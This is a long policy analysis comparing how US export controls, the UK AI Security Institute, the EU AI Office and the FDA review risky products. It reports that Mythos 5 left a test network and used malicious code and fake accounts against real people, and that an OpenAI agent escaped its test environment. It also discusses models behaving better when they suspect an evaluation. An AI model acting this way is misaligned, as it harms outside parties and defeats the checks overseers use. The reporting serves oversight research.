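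*Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, published by ITPro, reports that Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". As conditions of approval, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments. The commitment on future models had little to do with fixing Fable 5, but Anthropic had little bargaining power while its main product was off the market. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June order.

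### What outsiders could not check

The government published no threshold. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, but didn't explain how to measure that level. Some officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, considers that standard unattainable at present, which would let the government use it to suspend any model.

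Anthropic conceded that the industry had no agreed scale for the severity of a bypass and proposed one. It would rate a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily they can find it. The criteria are sensible, but Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the scale would presumably apply to their models too.

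The government also gave no written reasons for its decisions. Lutnick's first letter cited laws but not the facts that justified using them, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg published a copy. In the second letter, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, but Axios noted in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that it was still unclear how Anthropic had met the government's concerns. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amodei had by then taken a smaller role in the talks, and that people close to them had told Bloomberg this reduced friction. Personal relations shouldn't affect a verdict on safeguards, and without written reasons nobody can show that they didn't affect this one.

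In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the U.S. House of Representatives asked Lutnick who had evaluated the models, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and who could restore access. In a letter of August 3, 2026, five U.S. senators were still asking how a company could rebut the evidence or have a decision reconsidered. Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed Commerce's work and said the law did not require interagency review for the kind of letter Commerce had issued.

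### The case for acting quickly and in secret

The administration reasoned, according to CyberScoop, that if American researchers could bypass the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. This is a serious argument. Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. A public consultation would have taken months, and a detailed public explanation might have led attackers to the flaw. The five senators harshly criticised the process but accepted that the government must be able to move fast when a risk is real.

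Weighing the two possible errors also supports a quick pause. Someone who thinks a wrongful release is nine times as harmful as a wrongful block should block a model when the probability of danger is above 10%. If a pause of a few days is only a tenth as harmful as a permanent block and prevents the same harm, it makes sense above about 1%. Officials who act on such weak evidence will often be wrong, which is acceptable only if they check quickly and reverse their mistakes. In June, customers did not know when the suspension would end. Legion claimed "existential" harm to its business, The Next Web reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

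Secrecy was justified for the bypass, and perhaps for intelligence about who might be using it, but it wasn't needed for the standard, the evaluator's name or the route of appeal.

### A more credible suspension

Rasser proposes that a new agency have 72 hours to check an urgent claim, after which it could issue a temporary order. Independent experts would then validate the finding, the agency would have to give its reasons in writing within 30 days, and courts could review the result. Remedies would depend on severity, so a narrow bypass might require only a patch and closer monitoring. Three days is very little time to test a frontier model, but Rasser argues that the agency would only be checking a single claim against results it already had. A dangerous model would still stay online during those three days, so it would be safer to pause it first and check afterwards.

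On June 12, Lutnick could have sent much the same letter, but with a three-day expiry. He would have given a reported bypass as the reason, without details, and disclosed that the report came from an investor and competitor. CAISI and a second team, perhaps from UK AISI, which already knew the model, would have tested whether the bypass gave attackers anything they could not get from other models. If not, Fable 5 would have been back by June 15, with a patch to follow. If the bypass did give attackers something new, the suspension would have continued with a written finding that Anthropic could contest, and CAISI would have published an unclassified summary under its own name.

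Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce, once it has worked out which capabilities concern it, could publish them as a general export control, so that all developers would know the threshold before releasing a model.

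## The British institute and the European scientific panel

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered two models off the market by letter. UK AISI had tested one model's safeguards but had no power to stop its release. The European Commission gained such a power in August and has so far only sent questions.

### A research team inside a ministry

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and now calls itself the world's largest government team of its kind. That is plausible, since it has at least 100 technical staff and a budget roughly eight times CAISI's. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years.

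Like CAISI, the institute is publicly funded, so its ministry's interests are a greater concern than developers' contracts. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day the ministry announced an agreement with Anthropic about using AI in public services. There is no evidence that the agreement affected any test, but it gave the ministry another reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models its staff test.

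Kyle changed the institute's focus with an announcement, much as Howard Lutnick did with CAISI four months later. A statute would make such changes harder. In November 2024 Kyle had said the government would legislate to make developers' testing agreements binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Almost two years later, the institute's website still described it as part of the department.

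The institute publishes results on single models, such as its evaluation of Mythos Preview, and a regular report on trends. The trends report is not meant to recommend policy, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This gives companies and ministers less to dispute, but it leaves others to interpret the results, starting with the ministry's press office. The institute's testers took several hours to find a universal bypass, compared with minutes for an earlier generation of models, but they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. The press release mentioned both findings and spoke of "huge strides", though a campaigner could have used the same data to write an alarming one.

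Developers use the institute's findings to strengthen their models, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, so the institute may also grade a safeguard it helped to improve.

### What a developer can withhold

UK AISI tests unreleased models by agreement, so a developer can refuse, hand over the model a few days before launch, or offer only the version that customers will get. The version affects what a test measures. When the institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills in the summer of 2026, it worked without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An ordinary customer running the same test on Fable 5 would have measured the safeguards as much as the model.

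If developers withdrew access, the institute could still examine any model that is sold to the public or available to download. But it could no longer test models in the weeks before release, when a finding can still change the product. It would also lose access to the versions without safeguards, so it could report little about what a thief could do with a stolen model.

Developers may also have some control over what evaluators publish. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, and that it had redacted nothing. Little is public about whether developers have similar rights over UK AISI's reports, or how long they may delay them. Developers would probably find it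 harder to silence a government body than a small non-profit. The institute could reduce the doubt by stating in each report, as METR did, who had the right to change it and what they changed.

The institute has shown that it will publish bad news about itself, even when the ministry could have tried to keep it quiet. In nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, Mythos 5 went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reported that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice until it changed the policy after the incident. It found no real-world harm. It published its first report on August 4 and a longer investigation in October, on the same day that Anthropic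 published its own.

### Europe's legal powers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules.

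The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can fine a developer just for refusing to answer a request. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) quoted a Commission spokesman as saying in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

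Three percent of OpenAI's annual revenue, at the November 2026 rate, would be $1.5 billion. In the earlier illustration, a 30-day delay to a new model postponed about $205 million in sales. On those figures, a developer that broke the rules to save a month would expect to gain only if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was below about 14%. Regulators rarely start with the maximum, so the actual deterrent is weaker than this calculation implies.

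The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the news site Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave outside evaluators and what they did with outside safety recommendations. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that a company that ignores a request gets a second one before any fine.

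More requests followed two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a report that both companies first handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found them insufficient and then made formal requests. In the same situation, UK AISI could only have asked the companies to volunteer more documents.

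It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers say the Act's research exemption excludes testing before release, but Stan reported that the Commission's power to evaluate models extends to that period, so a court will probably have to decide. The Act also doesn't require developers to get the Commission's approval before launching a model.

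The AI Office is also short of staff. Its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

### Sixty experts and the qualified alert

The Act gives the AI Office a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) sets out the rules. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. The panel must include at least one expert from each EU country and each of a few close neighbours, with a maximum of three per country. At least 80% of members must come from those countries. Members may not take instructions from anyone, and each publishes a declaration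 of interests.

A member also cannot work for a developer or have a contract with one during the term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Applicants can read that rule in advance, whereas CAISI had published nothing like it when Collin Burns lost the directorship after four days. But the ban covers only the term, so a member could come from a developer or leave for one, and outsiders would have to judge past ties from the declaration. The renewable terms are also a weakness, because a member who wants a second one has a reason not to annoy the Commission. A single longer term would avoid that.

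The European Commission appointed all 60 members on June 1, 2026, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It also published their names. The appointments do not seem to have caused any public dispute. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is one of several members with ties to a Cambridge research centre on AI, according to the University of Cambridge. The vice-chair is Nicolas Moës. Under the rules, the members recommend candidates for both posts by simple majority, and the Commission may then appoint them.

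The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert", which it can issue if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete EU-wide risk, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk and should carry the extra duties. An alert needs a simple majority (31 votes if every member takes part) and must give the facts and reasoning behind it. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model, ask for changes or formally add it to the systemic-risk group. Panel members may carry out the evaluation themselves.

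A third of the members, or 20 people, can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse. An alert doesn't force the Commission to act either, but it would give the Commission a written warning from 31 named scientists that a model was dangerous. If officials did nothing and something went wrong, they would have to explain why they hadn't acted.

The panel had not publicly issued an alert by late November. It met in person for the first time on November 23, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, and was still working out the scope of its first projects. It had already helped write questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, including whether the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. That is a modest start, but an alert would have added little while the Commission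 was already questioning the companies.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

With 40 people, the Commission cannot test every model, so much depends on evaluators whom developers bring in. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most powerful models for systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception is easy to abuse in such a small field unless someone other than the developer decides who counts as suitable.

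The AI Office has begun to do that. In July 2026 it consulted experts from 19 organisations about a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. An independent evaluator should be free of the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence", according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission picked the participants partly for their experience in running evaluations, so some of them were presumably commenting on how it would score their own employers, which is hard to avoid at this stage. The AI Office did at least publish a report on their concerns and its replies.

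The rules on publication are still undecided. The AI Office plans a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who get much the same access as a developer's employees for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks on what grounds a developer might redact or delay a report and for how long, whether the report should say if the missing parts affect its conclusions, and whether evaluators need cooling-off periods. Good answers would also help UK AISI, which could copy them into its own agreements.

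### When the model suspects a test

Access and independence don't help much if the test is unreliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by giving it a chance to deceive someone. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

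This weakens a reassuring result much more than an alarming one. Suppose an examiner puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 30% before the test, and the test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 8%, and an alarming result raises it to about 97%.

If dangerous models often recognise the test and behave safely during it, the test might catch only 20% of them. The chance that a model is dangerous is then about 26% after a clean result, barely lower than before the test, and still about 90% after an alarming one. Someone who would block any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous should accept a clean result in the first case but not in this one.

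An alarming result can also mislead, because a harmless model might attack imaginary victims if it thinks the exercise is a game. If 10% of safe models did this, a model with an alarming result in the second case would have only a 46% chance of being dangerous. A developer can therefore always object that its model was playing along.

UK AISI's investigation of the July incident bears on this defence, because the victims were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the exercise in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.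 That seems right, at least when the model has poor grounds for thinking it is in one.

The 96% figure does not measure how far suspicion changes behaviour, since a model can suspect it is in a test and still do what it would have done anyway. In its own audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. These signs appeared in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody knows how far to discount a clean result.

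According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have detected the test. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the first explanation, though it could still be right. Both sides published their analyses, so other researchers can at least examine the disagreement, which they couldn't do with CAISI's "extraordinarily strong" verdict on Fable 5.

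### What legal powers add

An evaluator with a legal right to information and access is more credible because it doesn't have to please a developer to see the next model. UK AISI lacks that right, so readers of a mild report have to trust that its staff never considered future access. The EU's AI Office has the right, so readers will have less reason to doubt its mild reports once it has tested models, but for now it mostly reads what companies send. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three campaign groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them.

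Legal powers don't improve a test, and they give developers more reason to challenge it. A company that faces a $1.5 billion fine will pay lawyers and scientists to look for every flaw in the evidence, and given the current state of the science, they will find many. The Commission will probably find it easier to defend acting after a model has caused harm than demanding changes based on a disputed forecast.

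The powers also attract political pressure. In September, the New York Times reported that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, given the economic and geopolitical damage if other countries did not follow. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also runs the EU's trade policy, so a decision to withdraw an American model would quickly become a dispute with Washington. UK AISI gives foreign governments less to object to because it only publishes results.

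The best arrangement is probably to give the testers a legal right of access to the model and leave the release decision to someone else, who must respond publicly to their findings. The EU's scientific panel comes fairly close to this on paper, although nothing obliges the Commission to respond publicly to an alert. Britain could adopt this arrangement by passing the law that Kyle promised in 2024, with a right of access, a duty to publish and a separate decision-maker.

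## Drug approval in the United States: expert committees, company fees and deadlines

No company may sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Unlike UK AISI, the FDA has a legal right to the evidence. It has also been refusing drugs for decades, whereas the European Commission has not yet withdrawn an AI model. The FDA often asks outside experts to vote in public on difficult drugs. Hundreds of these votes are on record, so researchers have been able to check whether verdicts differ with advisers' financial interests and agency deadlines.

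### How the FDA decides

A drug's maker runs and pays for the trials, usually after discussing their design with the FDA. It then applies for approval and hands over its data, including the records of individual patients. The agency's doctors, statisticians and chemists redo the main analyses, question the company and inspect its factories. Since 1962 the law has required substantial evidence that a drug works, as well as evidence that it is safe. If the FDA turns the application down, it sends a "complete response letter" that lists the problems and often suggests how to fix them, and the company can then try again.

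The FDA can also ask an advisory committee for advice on a drug. Daval, Teng and colleagues counted 18 committees on human drugs active between 2010 and 2021 (*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, 2023). Most members are doctors and scientists from outside the agency. The others represent patients, consumers and industry, and the industry representative cannot vote. The FDA publishes briefing papers. At the meeting, FDA staff and the company present their cases, and members of the public speak. The committee votes on questions the FDA has written.

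The law leaves the decision to the FDA, which must answer for it to Congress and the courts. There are also practical reasons not to let the committee decide. It spends a day or two on a drug that FDA staff have studied for months, and its members then return to their own jobs. A binding vote would also make every seat more valuable to the company whose product is under review.

### The open-meeting law

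The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers the FDA's committees and many others across the government. Congress passed it amid complaints that industries were advising officials in private. An agency must announce each meeting in advance, admit the public except in unusual cases, keep minutes and make the committee's papers available. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA had closed only two of 409 drug meetings to the public over 12 years.

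The Act also requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view, and requires safeguards against undue influence by the appointing official or by special interests. These duties are much harder to enforce than the open-meeting rule, whose violations are easy to see. People can disagree about whether a panel of 12 cardiologists is balanced, and judges have been reluctant to decide. The Act doesn't oblige an agency to follow a committee's advice.

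### Advisers with company ties

The specialists who know most about a disease often work with the companies that make drugs for it, so the FDA has long used waivers to let advisers take part despite a financial conflict. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes the two tests the agency applied in 2006: whether the interest was too small to be likely to affect the adviser's integrity, and whether the need for the adviser outweighed the conflict. The agency automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company.

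In 2005 an FDA advisory committee considered three painkillers of a type that could cause heart attacks, including Vioxx, which its maker had already taken off the market. The ten advisers with ties to the companies voted 9 to 1 to keep another of the drugs, Bextra, on sale and 9 to 1 to let Vioxx return, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The full committee narrowly backed both drugs, by 17 to 13 for Bextra and 17 to 15 for Vioxx. Without those ten, it would have voted 12 to 8 against Bextra and 14 to 8 against Vioxx. The FDA was free to overrule its advisers, which favoured safety in this case. It had Bextra withdrawn within two months, and Vioxx never came back.

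That meeting was unusual, though. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined the transcripts of all 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting adviser disclosed a conflict at 73% of them, but the FDA excluded only 1% of committee members. At 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a particular product, removing advisers with conflicts would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 and more favourable at 8, but would not have changed any outcome.

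Advisers with any conflict of interest were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug. The effect came from advisers with ties to a competitor, who were 20% more likely to support it, while those with ties to the drug's own maker showed no clear tendency. This is strange, because someone who wanted to please a competitor would normally vote against the drug. It is more likely that doctors who work with industry think better of new drugs in general. However, only 11 meetings were suitable for testing ties to the maker, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of those ties. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for fuller disclosure. The finding that no outcome would have changed is more believable because it did not help the group's campaign.

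Congress still tightened the rules. The Canadian medical journal CMAJ reported in 2006 that Representative Maurice Hinchey had attached to the FDA's budget a restriction on advisers with conflicts of interest. In 2007 a broader law required the agency to cut its rate of waivers for such advisers by about a quarter over five years. The FDA then had trouble filling committee seats, and in 2012 Congress dropped the limit on waivers.

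A larger study two years later, Pham-Kanter (2014), analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers between 1997 and 2011. Advisers with ties only to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting for the maker that unconflicted advisers had. Those who served on an advisory board for the maker alone had almost five times the odds. Advisers who also had ties to the maker's competitors were not measurably different from unconflicted advisers.

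If an adviser without conflicts had a 60% chance of voting yes, then on Pham-Kanter's figures the chance would be about 69% for an adviser with ties only to the drug's maker, and about 88% for one who sits only on the maker's advisory board. Money may not be the cause, because a company will tend to invite doctors who already believe in its drug. Even so, the FDA has good reason to keep such doctors off the panel, since they have probably made up their minds.

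*Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, by contrast, found little significant evidence that advisers voted in their financial interests. After Congress in effect excluded advisers with conflicts, the committees' average expertise fell sharply and, against expectations, they voted for approval more often. This before-and-after comparison may also reflect other changes, such as a different mix of drugs. Still, the result is a warning for AI, where the pool of experts is much smaller than in medicine and a broad ban on experts with conflicts would remove more of the people who can spot a bad test.

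Taken together, the studies favour barring only advisers who work exclusively for the company under review. This would deal with the strongest recorded bias and leave most specialists available. An AI evaluator could likewise bar people who advise only the developer whose model it is testing.

### Payments after the vote

Conflict-of-interest rules usually deal with past and current interests. The FDA asks about an adviser's finances up to the meeting and about any future employer, but not about fees the adviser may earn later. In an investigation published in Science (2018), Charles Piller checked federal records of industry payments from 2013 to 2016 for 107 doctors who had voted on 28 drugs as FDA advisers between 2008 and 2014. Forty of them had received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of drugs that their panels had voted to approve, or from competitors.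 Of those 40, 26 received more than $100,000 and seven received more than $1 million.

Much of this was research money rather than income. Jonathan Halperin, a cardiologist who voted on the anti-clotting drug Brilinta, told Science that more than $1.9 million attributed to him had gone from the company to Duke University, for a study whose data monitoring committee he chaired. Piller also didn't compare doctors who voted yes with similar doctors who voted no or never served. Companies and the FDA both hire prominent specialists, so many of these doctors would probably have earned industry money even if they had never voted. The figures don't show that anyone sold a vote, but an adviser who expects such work has a reason to favor the company, and Halperin agreed that the prospect of later rewards could bias people.

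The investigation also found that, of the 17 doctors who received the most money after voting, 11 had acknowledged in medical journals, around the time of their service, that they had support from a competitor. Five of these also had support from the maker of a drug they reviewed. The FDA had not publicly noted any of these ties, though it could have found them in published articles, as Piller did. The agency relied on advisers to report their own interests, and when Piller asked for two doctors' forms, it said it could not find them.

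Some medical organisations ask the people who write treatment guidelines to avoid ties with affected companies for a period afterwards. David Kessler, a former FDA commissioner, told Science that a ban on later payments was worth discussing but would have "a lot of thorny aspects", including the loss of some experts. The FDA has no such ban, and the EU's rules for its scientific panel on AI don't include one either.

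Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has concentrated on scientists' conflicts of interest, although drug companies also fund many of the groups in which its committees' patient and consumer representatives are active.

### How often the FDA overrules its advisers

By November 2022 the FDA had acted in line with 262 of the 298 committee votes that Daval and colleagues could compare, or 88%. The advisers may persuade the agency, or they may be good at predicting what it was going to do. The agency might also choose panels that will agree with it, and temporary appointments give it room to do so. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reported that half of the voting members at 88 meetings were temporary. The majority view among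 temporary members matched the FDA's decision 87.5% of the time, against 80.7% for permanent members. Stacking panels would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap is small enough to be chance.

Whether the FDA looks stricter or more lenient than its advisory committees depends on how long after the vote one counts its decisions. A year after the vote, it had not approved 22 of the 149 new drugs that committees had supported and had approved 8 of the 66 they had opposed, so it looked stricter. By November 2022 it looked more lenient, because only 5 supported drugs were still unapproved while 20 opposed drugs had gone on sale. The November 2022 counts leave out votes that a later vote had replaced.

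Much of that change has an innocent explanation, because companies often had time to collect better data after a negative vote. Drugs approved after a negative vote took a median of 700 days to win approval, compared with 74 days after a positive one. But the FDA rarely asked its advisers to review the new data. In the eight cases where it held a second vote, the committee supported the drug and the FDA approved it, so a second vote posed little threat to approval.

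*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) studied 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 and also found the FDA less likely than its committees to approve a product when the two disagreed. The agency was more lenient than its committees on safety measures for products already on sale, such as new warnings. It departed from the committee after 13 of 27 meetings, and in 12 of those it failed to take a recommended safety step within a year, according to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*. Daval and colleagues, who allowed more time and looked only at drugs, found 3 departures in 26. The FDA may often have acted on safety advice, but only after more than a year, while patients were taking the products.

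Zhang and colleagues found no link between the FDA's disagreements with its advisory committees and media coverage, public speakers or advisers' conflicts of interest. The agency was more likely to disagree with a divided committee than with a united one, as one would expect if it were weighing the arguments.

The bigger change is that the FDA consults its expert committees less often. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that the share of new drugs sent to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The work that meetings require and the disruption of the pandemic may explain some of the decline. But officials who don't have to hold a public vote can also avoid one that might go badly, and counts of how often the FDA disagrees with its committees leave out those cases.

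### Aduhelm

The best-known departure concerned Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because an early analysis suggested that they would fail. With more data, one trial appeared to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline slightly, while the other still showed no benefit. On November 6, 2020, the FDA asked its committee whether it could reasonably treat the favorable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

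The FDA approved Aduhelm anyway in June 2021, through a faster route called accelerated approval. This route lets the agency rely on a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, provided the company runs another trial. The measurement was the drug's effect on amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The committee had not voted on whether this effect justified approval, and an FDA official had told it the previous November that the agency was not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit. An expert vote constrains an agency less if the agency can change the grounds for approval afterwards.

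Three members resigned in protest, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. His resignation gives readers a reason to check the study's treatment of the FDA, although anyone can recount the public votes and approval dates it relies on.

The FDA had reasons to approve Aduhelm, since Alzheimer's patients had few options and the law allowed accelerated approval. In 2023 the agency gave full approval to a similar drug, Leqembi, after a trial showed that it modestly slowed decline. That trial gives some support to the theory about amyloid, but it doesn't show that Aduhelm worked, and the FDA did not have its results in 2021.

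The FDA's acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, asked the health department's inspector general to investigate contacts between Biogen and the agency's staff. In December 2022, the staff of two House committees reported that the approval process had been "rife with irregularities". They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in a single year, and criticised them for writing a joint briefing document for the expert committee. Close contact helps a company design a good trial, but an agency can hardly claim to judge a drug independently if it writes the case for that drug with its maker.

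Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided in April 2022 to pay for Aduhelm only in clinical trials. Several large hospitals had already declined to give it. Biogen had first priced the drug at $56,000 a year. It sold very little and announced in January 2024 that it would discontinue the drug, citing commercial reasons rather than concerns about safety or effectiveness.

So the vote did not prevent the approval, but it probably helped to end the drug's use. Medicare reviewed the evidence itself and would have had doubts without the committee. However, doctors and insurers could point to a panel of specialists who had seen the data and rejected it. The meeting had also made an FDA statistician's dissenting analysis public before the decision. If the advisers had voted in private, outsiders would have learned in June 2021 only that the FDA had approved a drug. Patients who took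 it in the meantime still bore its risks, including brain swelling and bleeding.

Because the record was public, the decision also hurt the FDA. Daval and colleagues describe the case as a lesson in how an agency can harm its reputation by overruling advisers without adequate justification. The decision doesn't seem to have started a trend. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* cites a study that found only six approvals against a negative vote between 2017 and 2022.

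### What companies pay for

Drug companies pay for much of the FDA's review of new drugs. In the late 1980s, companies complained that the FDA was slow, and the agency complained that it was short of staff. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees and the FDA commits to deadlines. A 1997 revision set a 10-month goal for standard reviews and kept the six-month goal for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). By 2008, the fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent reviewing new drugs.

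The conflict of interest that critics saw in this arrangement is milder than it sounds. A company owes the application fee, about $4.3 million in fiscal 2025, whether or not the FDA approves its drug. Companies also pay a yearly fee for each approved product, but the law sets the total that the FDA may collect, so another approval mostly spreads the same total over more products. A company that dislikes the FDA's decision also cannot take its fee to another American regulator, whereas a factory that hires its own inspector can hire a different one.

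The fees also sped up reviews, as Congress wanted. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Approving a life-saving drug 14 months sooner saves many lives.

The fee programme's weakness is its renewal process. The programme expires every five years unless Congress extends it, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each extension. The current programme runs until the end of September 2027. A single company can't punish the agency for refusing to approve a drug, but the industry as a whole can make renewal difficult, and reviewers' jobs depend on renewal. The goals also mostly measure speed, because missed deadlines are easier to count than the harms that careful review prevented.

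### Approvals just before a deadline

No law requires the FDA to meet its deadlines, and a rejection letter meets them as well as an approval does, so a reviewer who runs out of time can reject the drug. But a rejection brings an argument with the company and often a second review, so a tired team with an unresolved doubt may find approval easier.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, tested this with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in a March 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Of the first group, 14% later had a serious safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or a "black box" warning (the strongest kind on a drug label), compared with 3% of the other drugs.

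The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that the team had left out four or five black box warnings, but he replied that the agency's own records also had errors, and he put the raw data online. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. The correction reduced the gap from almost fivefold to threefold. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few missing warnings made a large difference.

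Carpenter and other colleagues published a follow-up in 2012. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that it contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables (other factors that could explain the link). Clark Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also disputed the first paper, so the critics had a stake in the dispute. Their second objection is still serious, because straightforward drugs get approved early while difficult ones take up all the available time, and difficult drugs may simply be more dangerous.

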